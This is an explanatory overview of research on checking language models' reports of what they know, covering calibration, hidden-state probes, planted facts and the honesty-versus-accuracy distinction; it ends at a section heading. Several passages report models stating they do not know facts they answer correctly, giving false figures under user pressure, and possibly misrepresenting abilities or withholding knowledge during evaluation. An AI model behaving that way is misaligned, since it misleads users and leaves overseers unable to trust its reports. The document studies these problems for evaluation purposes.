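# How to validate a model's self-reports of its knowledge before a general test of self-knowledge exists

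## What it means to check a model's report of its own knowledge

AI models often make knowledge reports, which are statements about what they know, do not know or can answer, including any confidence they state. For example, a chatbot may answer a question with "I don't know what that document says", or give an answer and add that it is 90% sure. People act on these reports. A lawyer who reads that the chatbot does not know the document looks for it elsewhere, and a researcher testing a model's forecasts may rely on its statement that it does not already know the outcomes.

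The model's reply that it does not know the document is true if the model never received the text or retained nothing from it. Testing the reply requires a copy of the document, so that the tester can ask about details and check the answers. A run of right answers shows that the reply was false. Wrong answers are much weaker evidence that it was true, because a model can have information and fail to produce it.

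Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, ran a version of this check on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy. For Intel's closing share price for January 2021, GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, chose the option that combined "I do not know this value" with a best guess of 55.51, the correct price. One correct guess among four values is weak evidence, but when the researchers simply asked for the values, GPT-5 was right on 61% of the facts it had said it did not know, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

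No general test can establish whether a model's report of its own knowledge is accurate. Evaluators have partial methods, and understanding them requires a few facts about how the models work.

### How a language model produces answers

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The computation uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the program on a very large body of text. Anything the model can tell a user about contracts or share prices without looking it up comes from these parameters, which contain no list of facts that anyone could read.

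The same question can get different answers because the program usually picks tokens partly at random. Evaluators therefore use sampling, which means asking a question many times and counting how often each answer appears. They can also use the model's hidden states, the long rows of numbers it computes at each step between the input text and the output probabilities. An evaluator with access to these can train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden states to predict, for example, whether an answer is right.

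In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used both techniques on three small open models. For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers, then compared how well the model's output probabilities and a probe ranked right answers above wrong ones. The probe did better in every model, by an average of 40% in relative terms. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Information that only a probe can reach counts as the model's knowledge under some standards of knowing but not others.

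Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples after the main training. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant, which also shapes how the assistant talks about itself, including when it answers "I don't know". Experimenters use it to teach a model chosen facts, so they have a record of what they taught it.

The training cutoff is the date at which the training text ends. Developers usually publish one, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated date. The only strict upper limit is the release date, and even that fails if the developer later adds new information to the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

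### Four kinds of knowledge report

Whether one answer is right or wrong can't show whether the model's stated confidence in it was accurate, since a model that is rightly 90% sure is still wrong one time in ten. Evaluators therefore collect many answers and look for two properties. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the model is right. Discrimination means that stated confidence tends to be higher on items the model gets right than on items it gets wrong. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy before fine-tuning, which improved it substantially across ten models and five datasets.

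A claim to know or not know a particular fact is simpler to check, at least where the fact is on record. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts that Qian and colleagues asked it about, but answered 76% correctly. (The gap is approximate because only the 76% excludes items that a model could get right by repeating last month's figure.) When GPT-5 did claim to know a fact, it was right 95% of the time. Two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba erred in the other direction, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but answering only 36% or 37% correctly.

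Some reports concern the extent of a model's knowledge, such as how much it knows about a subject or up to what date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked many models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for the date at which the answers abruptly got worse. For xAI's Grok-4, that date was late 2024, which matches the company's statement, but Grok-4 itself gave November 2023. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) found that some models have a sense of how much they know about the topics in its benchmark, but cautions that this may not hold for every topic.

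Reports about which tasks a model can do come up when the model works as an agent, taking many steps on a user's behalf. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Models can remain overconfident even after doing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model from Google estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, but the actual rate was 22%.

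### Three ways a report fails

Sometimes a model is mistaken about what it knows. In tests by Qian and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, but it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Nothing in the questions rewarded pretending to know, so the model was most likely just wrong.

A model's report can also differ from what its internal state indicates. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were before the event in question. The rate at which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The instruction invites a kind of role play, so deceit is probably the wrong word, but the reports no longer tracked knowledge that the model still had and used.

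A model's report of its own knowledge may just repeat what people usually say about AI. Training text often mentions that chatbots make things up and have a cutoff date, and a model can reproduce those remarks without drawing on anything about itself. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes an analogous case in a model trained on Classical Chinese. The model's probabilities separated real historical events from invented ones, but it hedged more on questions it knew than on questions it did not, because hedging is a rhetorical convention in classical texts. "As an AI, I may be wrong about this" could easily be a convention learned from training text too.

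A model that lowers its confidence on questions that seem difficult can look as if it knows what it knows. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that this behavior may make a model more reliable in practice without reflecting any awareness of its own knowledge. The model's confidence will be misleading when it can answer a question that looks hard or cannot answer one that looks easy.

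An outside observer often cannot tell whether a model estimated its knowledge poorly or gave a report that didn't reflect its estimate. Pęzik and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, two years before the date at which its answers got worse. They suggest that the cause was either very cautious fine-tuning or poor self-assessment. Training text about older models, which had earlier cutoffs, would produce the same error. The remedy depends on the cause, since training a model to estimate its knowledge better won't fix a report that isn't based on the estimate.

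### Accuracy without honesty, and honesty without accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) distinguishes accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs match the truth, from honesty, which is whether its statements match its beliefs. Evaluators often confuse the two. The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally, but gives a figure under 5% when a user wants a flattering press statement, is accurate but dishonest. If a model has instead learned a wrong figure and gives it to everyone, it is honest but inaccurate.

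A high score for factual correctness is poor evidence that a model states what it takes to be true. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

Checking a model's reports of its knowledge requires distinguishing whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy from whether it matches its internal state. Suppose a model's internal state corresponds to 95% certainty, but it states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but misreports its internal state. For this reason, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor and regulate their own processing, treats the match between expressed and internal uncertainty as a separate property. It cites several studies in which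 leading models largely lacked this property.

Honesty is the harder of the two to measure, because the evaluator needs to know the model's belief as well as its statement. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. This is sensible for questions about poverty rates, but it judges one of the model's outputs by another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

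### What a general test would need

A general test would have to cover every kind of knowledge a model might report on. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) says that ordinary benchmarks "probe only the slice someone thought to test". That project has a model write a whole encyclopedia from memory and then audits a sample of the claims, which covers a much wider range of knowledge but still misses whatever the model leaves out.

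A general test would also need ground truth, meaning facts established without relying on the model's report, against which an evaluator can check it. Using hidden states as ground truth is difficult because asking a model about them can change them. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as happiness or focus from 0 to 9, and used probes to measure the same states before and after the rating question. The question shifted the measurements, and the ratings tracked the later measurements much better than the earlier ones. The study measured emotional states rather than knowledge, so it suggests only that knowledge reports might have the same problem.

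The evaluator would have to know how often the test passes a false report and how often it rejects a true one. The test would also have to resist influence by the model, which supplies the answers and, as Liu and colleagues note, might misrepresent its abilities during an evaluation.

Existing benchmarks partly meet these requirements. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its benchmark as comprehensive, with 14,381 items on 15 abilities. The section on the boundaries of knowledge checks the model's reports against an independent key. The model answers a very hard exam question, then says yes or no to whether it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of items on which that yes or no matches whether the answer was correct. A model that gets 10% of the questions right and always says no would therefore score 90% without any self-knowledge.

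Cacioli (2026) writes in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* that no standardised tool exists and offers one with 524 items, which he ran on 20 models. After most answers, the model must keep or withdraw the answer. The main measure is the difference in withdrawal rates between wrong and right answers, so a model gains nothing on it by always keeping or always withdrawing. Only eight items deal directly with the boundaries of knowledge, though, and every model scored between 50% and 75% on them. The classification of models also depends heavily on its thresholds, since moving them by five percentage points puts nine or ten of the 20 in a different class.

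Qian and colleagues have the most reliable reference answers, because the values come from public records, but they cover only monthly financial facts from one country. Ren and colleagues come closest to a known error rate. They compared their automated scoring with hand labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement, but this tests only the scoring, not whether the neutral answers reveal beliefs. In their July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues found similar problems across the field. Researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition in language models, and the benchmarks are tied to particular tasks, measure different skills and partly reflect general ability.

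### The circularity

These shortcomings arise because the validation is circular. An evaluator wants a model's knowledge reports in order to learn what the model knows, but needs to know that already to validate them.

Some of a model's reports about what it knows are easy to check. For example, anyone can look up Intel's share price, ask the model for it and grade the answer. But an evaluator who can do this hardly needs the model's report about that fact. Reports are most useful when nobody has the answer or when there are far too many questions to ask, which is also when they are hardest to check.

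Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a model answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers can reward correct answers about the measurements, but they cannot directly reward correct answers about whether the sun was shining, because they have no record of it. Training could produce a model that honestly reports its best estimate of the sunshine, or one that gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. The two models behave alike on every question the developers can grade. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies on feedback and uses only the model's behaviour is certain to produce the honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

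The theorem concerns certainty, so it does not show that honest models are unlikely. It is about training, but the same difficulty arises in testing, because two models that give the same reports wherever an evaluator can check may still differ elsewhere. Relying on the unchecked reports therefore requires some further reason to think that the model produces them in the same way as the checked ones.

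## What counts as a model knowing something

An evaluator who wants to check the report "I know this" must first decide what would make it true. Philosophers don't agree on an answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. It also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions. Researchers who test models usually pick a test and leave the definition open. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used four tests: the model's yes or no to a statement, the scores it gave to "yes" and "no", a probe on its hidden states, and the facts it got right in a longer text.

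Most tests of a model's self-reports use one of five standards for what counts as knowing something. Suppose a model says it knows who designed the Harrow Bridge, and the right answer is Ines Okafor (both are invented). That report can be true by some of these standards and false by others.

| Standard | What counts as knowing | What happens in the example | "I know this" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
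| One correct answer | The model answers correctly on a single try | It answers "Ines Okafor" | True |
| Consistently correct answers | It answers correctly on repeated tries and rewordings | It names other people in four of ten further tries | False |
| Recognition | It picks the true item out among decoys | It picks Okafor from four names, whatever their order | True |
| Readable hidden states | A probe can find the right answer in its hidden states | A probe ranks Okafor above every other name | True |
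| Use | It draws on the fact in other tasks | It leaves the bridge out of a list of Okafor's works | False |

Output consistency is how often a model gives the same answer, right or wrong. A model that named the same wrong designer every time would have perfect output consistency but would still fail a test that requires consistently correct answers.

### Right once and right every time

Even on easy questions, a model that is right once may be wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 86%. They scored 100%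 when one success in several tries was enough, so they had the ability to solve the prompts.

The benchmark tests perception, counting and reasoning more than stored facts, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Kelly and colleagues also kept only starting prompts that at least one model had failed, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary easy questions. The gap also depends on the number of tries. If a model is right on 97% of independent tries, it gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time.

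In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked 13 models each question eight times. By their definition, a model *encodes* a fact if more than half of its answers are right on at least one of two easy prompts, both of which include the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact. It *knows* the fact if more than half of its answers are right on each of four questions without that passage. Two of the four questions are reversed. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is where Oasis played its first gig, and a reverse question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

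The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting them reason in writing first cut the failures to 11% or 12%. So when a model says "I don't know", it may be right that it can't answer immediately, even though it could answer after reasoning.

Rephrasing a question made no significant difference, but reversing it did. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. An evaluator who tests consistency only by rephrasing the question would miss failures caused by reversing it. Rare facts were also harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, but could directly recall only 63% of those.

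### Picking the true answer out among decoys

A model can recognise a fact that it cannot produce. When Calderon and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine.

In the test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 often picked the right value when given options for facts it had said it did not know. It may have been unable to produce those values without the options. If so, "I do not know this value" was true of what it could recall but not of what it could recognize.

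Forensic examiners use the Concealed Information Test to check whether a suspect recognizes a detail of a crime, without needing a confession. They present the true detail among plausible decoys and look for a stronger response to it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test into the Probe of Internal Recognition, which looks for recognition in the model's hidden states, so it works even if the model picks a wrong answer on purpose.

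The method starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it subtracts the average hidden state at the ends of the wrong options from the hidden state at the end of the right option. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction *w*. On a new question, each option *j* gets the score *x<sub>j</sub>* · *w*, where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the hidden state at the end of that option. The score measures how far the state lies along *w*, and the option with the highest score counts as the one the model recognises.

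Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The probe still found the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. Balanced accuracy gives each answer position equal weight, so always favouring option A does not raise the score. On questions the models could not answer even when answering honestly, the probe reached 0.28 to 0.40, not far above the 0.25 expected by chance. If the probe were only detecting plausible answers, it should have done better on those questions too. In a related test on one model, a method that used only the text of the options reached 0.30, compared with 0.82 for the probe.

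Dingeto also tested the probe after unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the probe's accuracy on hazardous topics fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 it reached on questions the model had never been able to answer. When unlearning targeted only cybersecurity, accuracy fell to 0.34 on that topic, from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology, and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. The probe could still read many of the biology and chemistry answers. Among models that other researchers had put through unlearning, accuracy on biology fell to 0.36 or 0.38 in one, depending on the unlearning method, but only to 0.46 or 0.51 in another.

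A low score after unlearning does not prove the information is gone, because light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. The probe also cannot distinguish knowledge a model lost from knowledge it never had. It fails on models trained to evade it, which matters when a model might withhold knowledge during a test.

### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether hidden states contain much knowledge that a model's outputs do not show. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is true, but a signal learned on one kind of task did not transfer to others.

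Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For a given question, *K* is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the method scores the right answer higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if some method that uses its hidden states achieves a clearly higher average *K* than every method that uses only its output probabilities. Their probe outperformed output probabilities by an average of 40%.

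One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Ranking the answers by these probabilities ordered three of eight pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five right, and the probe got all eight. The probe's average advantage ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for Gemma.

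The conclusion drawn from a probe depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple counterexample to the idea that a wrong answer means the output has lost the information. In a yes-or-no version of the example, a model always answers "no", but the score it gives "yes" shows exactly when "yes" is right. A probe could then find the right answer every time the model made a mistake, but so could anyone who looked at the model's scores, because the information is still in the output.

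Some evidence for hidden knowledge is open to this objection because it compares a probe only with the model's preferred answer, and a probe can beat that answer without beating the best use of the model's output scores. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe recovered the right answer in 74% of trials where the model had answered wrongly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy when its answer is taken to be whichever of yes or no it rates more probable. The paper has good controls for whether the probe tracks the right thing, including pairs of questions with opposite answers, but they don't address this objection.

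The objection applies less to Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared their probe with the best of three output-based methods. However, they used only one wording per question because their experiments already required a lot of computation. Calderon and colleagues suggest that when knowledge seems to exist only inside a model, the model may be able to state it in the right context. They didn't test this on the same questions, but it fits their finding that models often complete a fact in its original passage but fail to recall it without the passage.

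What the probes detect is also in doubt. Servedio (2025) objects that many studies of truth in hidden states relied on unrealistic synthetic data. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and that some false answers have hidden states that largely overlap with those of true ones. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, found that on standard tests, probes on a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness no better than probes on another model's. They suspect this is because models tend to agree about answers, which would hide any advantage. Similarly, in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted whether an answer would be right better than a simple word-based classifier did, but not better than a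 language model fine-tuned to read the same text.

The case for hidden knowledge is therefore strongest in the setting Gekhman and colleagues studied, which used fairly small open models, hard factual questions and fixed wording. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a probe will find more than a good reading of the outputs would.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Researchers train a probe separately from the model, so the probe may find information that the model doesn't use. They can test this by changing the hidden states along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

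Some probes find information that the model seems not to use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many facts about the puzzle from the hidden states, but removing a probe's direction from those states changed the model's behaviour about as little as removing a random direction.

Dingeto's probe did better. Adding its direction to the hidden states of a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. In a second model, the figure was 12.2%. So the direction can influence the model's choice, but this doesn't show that the model needs it to answer. An attempt to show that by removing the direction was inconclusive.

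Such experiments can also be inconclusive. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information, because its method for changing the hidden states failed a check set in advance.

A probe may also measure something other than what its designer intended. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals. With allies, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one. On conversations with rivals, such a probe scored 0.006, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its readings were almost exactly the reverse of the truth, and an evaluator might conclude that the model had hidden or lost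 the value. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. Even this probe may only have read a copy of the value from the prompt, in which case its score wouldn't be evidence of what the model learned in training.

### Using the fact in other tasks

Some philosophers define knowledge partly by how it is used. Under one definition that Fierro and colleagues adapt, a model believes a fact only if it also believes everything that follows from it. No person meets that standard, since nobody who accepts the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem. A looser definition, based on the work of J. L. Austin, requires only the relevant consequences, and only with high probability. Under this definition, a model that knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also know that he lives in Miami.

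Researchers who edit facts inside models already apply a version of this standard. After changing a model's answer about which team Messi plays for, they check whether its answers about his league and the country where he lives also change.

A model's use of a fact is hard to score because a task draws on more than one fact. If a model gets Messi's home wrong, it may not know that footballers usually live near their clubs, or it may not know where Inter Miami plays. A model can also pass without much knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models, after heavy compression to save memory, still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. But the writing prompt contained the word, so the models only had to repeat it. A better test would require the fact without supplying it, and separately check that the model has everything else the task needs.

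### Naming the standard before the test

An evaluator must state the standard for knowing before testing. Someone who had already seen all five results for the Harrow Bridge could make the model's report count as true or false by choosing the standard afterward. The standard should also specify the number of tries, the rewordings, whether the model may think first, how plausible the decoys are, and which output-based method a probe must beat.

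The right standard for knowing depends on how someone will use the report. A lawyer who relies on a model's claim to know a document needs answers that are right every time. A researcher who relies on a model's claim not to know an event's outcome needs a more lenient standard of knowing, because an outcome that the model can only recognise might still influence its forecast. A stricter standard makes it harder for "I know" to be true and easier for "I don't know" to be true, so an evaluator who tests both kinds of report against one standard may be too easy on one of them.

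The evaluator should also state the standard in the question put to the model. For example, the evaluator can check the answer to "If I asked you ten times who designed the Harrow Bridge, would you be right every time?" If the question is only "Do you know who designed the Harrow Bridge?", the model's answer could be accurate in a sense of "know" that the evaluator did not test.

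## Fixing the right answer before asking the model

An evaluator should settle the right answers, like the standard for knowing, before questioning the model. Suppose a chatbot says it doesn't know what a contract says. The evaluator asks about the notice period anyway, the chatbot answers "probably about a month", and the contract gives thirty days. An evaluator who trusts the chatbot can dismiss this as a lucky guess about a standard clause, while one who suspects it of hiding something can count it as a right answer. A list of acceptable answers written beforehand removes that choice.

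For the contract, the procedure would go like this:

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The model doesn't know the contract" is too loose, so the evaluator writes "The model can't pick out the contract's terms any better than a guesser could."
2. Fix the standard and the key. This claim is about recognition, so the evaluator writes 40 questions with four options each and records the right option for every one.
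3. Set the pass mark. A guesser would get 10 of the 40 right on average and would get 16 or more about 3% of the time, so the evaluator might decide that 16 right answers refute the report.
4. Freeze the test items, including the wording and the order of the options, so that nobody can later drop a question because the answer to it was awkward.
5. Ask the model for its report and put the 40 questions to it, in separate conversations so that neither influences the other.
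6. Score the answers once. If the evaluator ran the test five times and kept the best score, a model that guessed every time would reach 16 about 12% of the time.

These figures assume that the wrong options are as tempting as the right one. Someone who has read many contracts would probably beat 25% without having seen this one. The evaluator can allow for that by giving the same questions to a model released before the contract existed and basing the pass mark on that model's score.

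Even a public fact can have more than one right answer. Statistical agencies revise their figures after publishing them, and when a company splits its shares, data services adjust its past prices. Qian and colleagues therefore scored every answer against the value that people saw at the time, undoing adjustments for later share splits. If they had not chosen the value beforehand, they could have accepted either of two inflation figures, depending on which one the model gave.

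Fixing the answer key before asking the model prevents the evaluator from adjusting it to fit the model's answers. To create the key, evaluators can train facts into a model, use facts they already have, or make up things that nobody could know about.

### Planted knowledge

Nobody knows everything a chatbot has read about Napoleon, so nobody can tell whether its account of him leaves out something it knows. When an experimenter uses planted knowledge, which is information put into a model by training, they have a complete record to check the model's account against.

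*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* describes an experiment of this kind with invented diaries. Each diarist wrote between one and eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document containing a few random details, such as "Time: Morning". After training, the researchers told the model to recall all of one diarist's entries in order. If Tom wrote three entries, a model that gives two has left one out, and a model that gives four has made one up. The answer counted as right only if it matched Tom's diary exactly, in both the number of entries and their content.

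The smaller models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. Larger models got the number right more often, but the size needed for this improvement depended on the type of model and the amount of training data. With 8,000 diarists in the training data, Google's Flan-T5 models recalled a seemingly random number at every size. With 32,000, the larger Flan-T5 models also did better. The models did no worse on diarists with eight entries than on diarists with one, which is surprising because a longer answer has more chances for error.

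In a second version of the experiment, the researchers put all of a diarist's entries into one training document. Every model did much better, and the Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect. So these models could memorize and reproduce the text, but they had trouble collecting entries from separate documents and stopping when there were no more, which is closer to what a model must do when asked what it knows about Napoleon.

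The models had a lot of practice at this task, because the training data included the question and the full answer for 90% of the diarists. The test used the remaining 10%. The largest model had about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models never stated how many entries they knew. A model that stops after Tom's third entry acts as if it knows there are three, but it might still give the wrong number if someone asked.

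Experimenters can also insert a concept directly into a model's hidden states while it runs and ask the model whether it detects the change. Shiller (2026) calls the results "fairly messy" in *LLM Introspection*.

### Checking that the training worked

Training a model on a fact doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. Suppose a model is trained on Tom's three entries but learns only two. If it recalls those two and stops, it has reported everything it knows, but an experimenter who checks its answer against the training record will mark it wrong. The record shows only what the model was taught, so the experimenter has to test separately what it learned.

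Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this in an experiment with planted preferences. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing between condos. The condos differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and Macbeth had a random weight between −100 and +100 for each. He chose whichever condo had the higher score

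ω<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + ω<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + ω<sub>5</sub>*x*<sub>5</sub>,

where ω<sub>*i*</sub> is his weight for an attribute and *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much of it the condo has, on a common scale. To take just two attributes, suppose his weights are +80 for quiet and −40 for ceiling height. A condo with 0.5 for quiet and 0.9 for ceiling height scores 40 − 36 = 4. One with 0.4 and 0.1 scores 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth takes the second, which is noisier but has lower ceilings.

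The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples contained only the choices and never the weights. The experiment then had two stages:

- To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and worked out which weights would best explain those choices. The correlation between these learned weights and the planted ones was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.
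- To get the self-reports, they asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and the learned ones was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

Scoring the reports against the learned weights was the right decision. Scoring them against the planted weights would have penalized a model that had learned the wrong weight for ceiling height and accurately reported what it had learned. The reports also could not affect the answer key, because it came from choices the models made in other conversations.

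The weights had to be random because a model could otherwise do well by guessing. Most buyers like high ceilings and quiet streets. If Macbeth liked them too, a model could report his preferences correctly by describing a typical buyer, without using anything it had learned about how it chooses for him. With random weights, Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so guessing from common sense doesn't help. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, since they never made a choice and reported weights in the same conversation.

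Common sense could still help the models report correctly if the training had only partly replaced their original preferences. Plunkett and colleagues checked for this by putting the same questions to the models without that training. Those models' reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so ordinary ideas about what buyers want explain very little of the result.

A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, because it means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the learned ones. Some of the shortfall may come from the learned weights, which are themselves estimates from 50 choices per character. A second round of fine-tuning, on examples of correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. That is close to the highest figure the researchers cite for people reporting their own weights, about 0.80.

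The same training also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted. The researchers tested these with 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence than the results for planted weights, because a model's unplanted preferences probably follow common sense, so a commonsense guess could match them. The researchers tested only reports about weights of this kind.

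Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models found their preference weights by introspection. Training a model to choose like Macbeth might also have taught it to describe itself as someone who dislikes high ceilings. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the reports are accurate can leave this question open, but it matters to anyone who wants to rely on reports about preferences that came from another kind of training.

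### Whether planted knowledge is like ordinary knowledge

Planted facts might also be a poor stand-in for ordinary ones. A model learns most facts during its main training, from mentions scattered through a huge amount of text, whereas it learns a planted fact from brief training on documents that all repeat it. If it stores the two kinds differently, its reports about planted facts could be better or worse than its reports about ordinary ones.

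Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how closely planted facts resemble ordinary ones. They planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and compared three methods: stating the fact in the instructions the model receives before a conversation, editing the parameters that seemed to hold the original fact, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true.

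One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used this fact, the researchers asked it for things like the code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Then they challenged the fact by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, and by having a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

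Editing the parameters worked badly throughout. A model given the fact in its instructions used it in its work but often abandoned it under pressure. Facts planted with documents mostly survived both tests. In a test on another model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not weaken them either.

The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text containing it. If this model says that it doesn't know of an inverse cube law of gravity, the evaluator can't tell whether the report is true.

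The researchers also applied a standard truth probe to hidden states. The probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the facts planted with documents as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about fairly recent events before it.

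A model may still believe a planted fact that a probe can pick out. Slocum and colleagues found that their invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. Planted facts that these probes missed may also differ in some way that a simple probe can't find.

Evaluators are therefore better off planting facts that contradict nothing the model has already learned, such as invented diaries or made-up recent events. The objection still has some force, since the harder test on hidden states used one small model and a handful of facts of each type. Planted facts are also unusually easy to absorb, because thousands of documents repeat them. A test on them may therefore reveal little about facts that appeared once or twice in the model's main training.

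Slocum and colleagues also report that the original model, when asked about the events after the training cutoff, declined half the time, saying that the event was too recent. The models trained on documents about those events gave the same reason 20% of the time. Some of those refusals may concern facts that the training failed to instil. But the answers the models did give were mostly consistent with the planted facts, so at least some of the refusals were probably false reports of ignorance, in which the models repeated a familiar remark about their cutoff that the training had made out of date.

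### Facts the evaluator already holds

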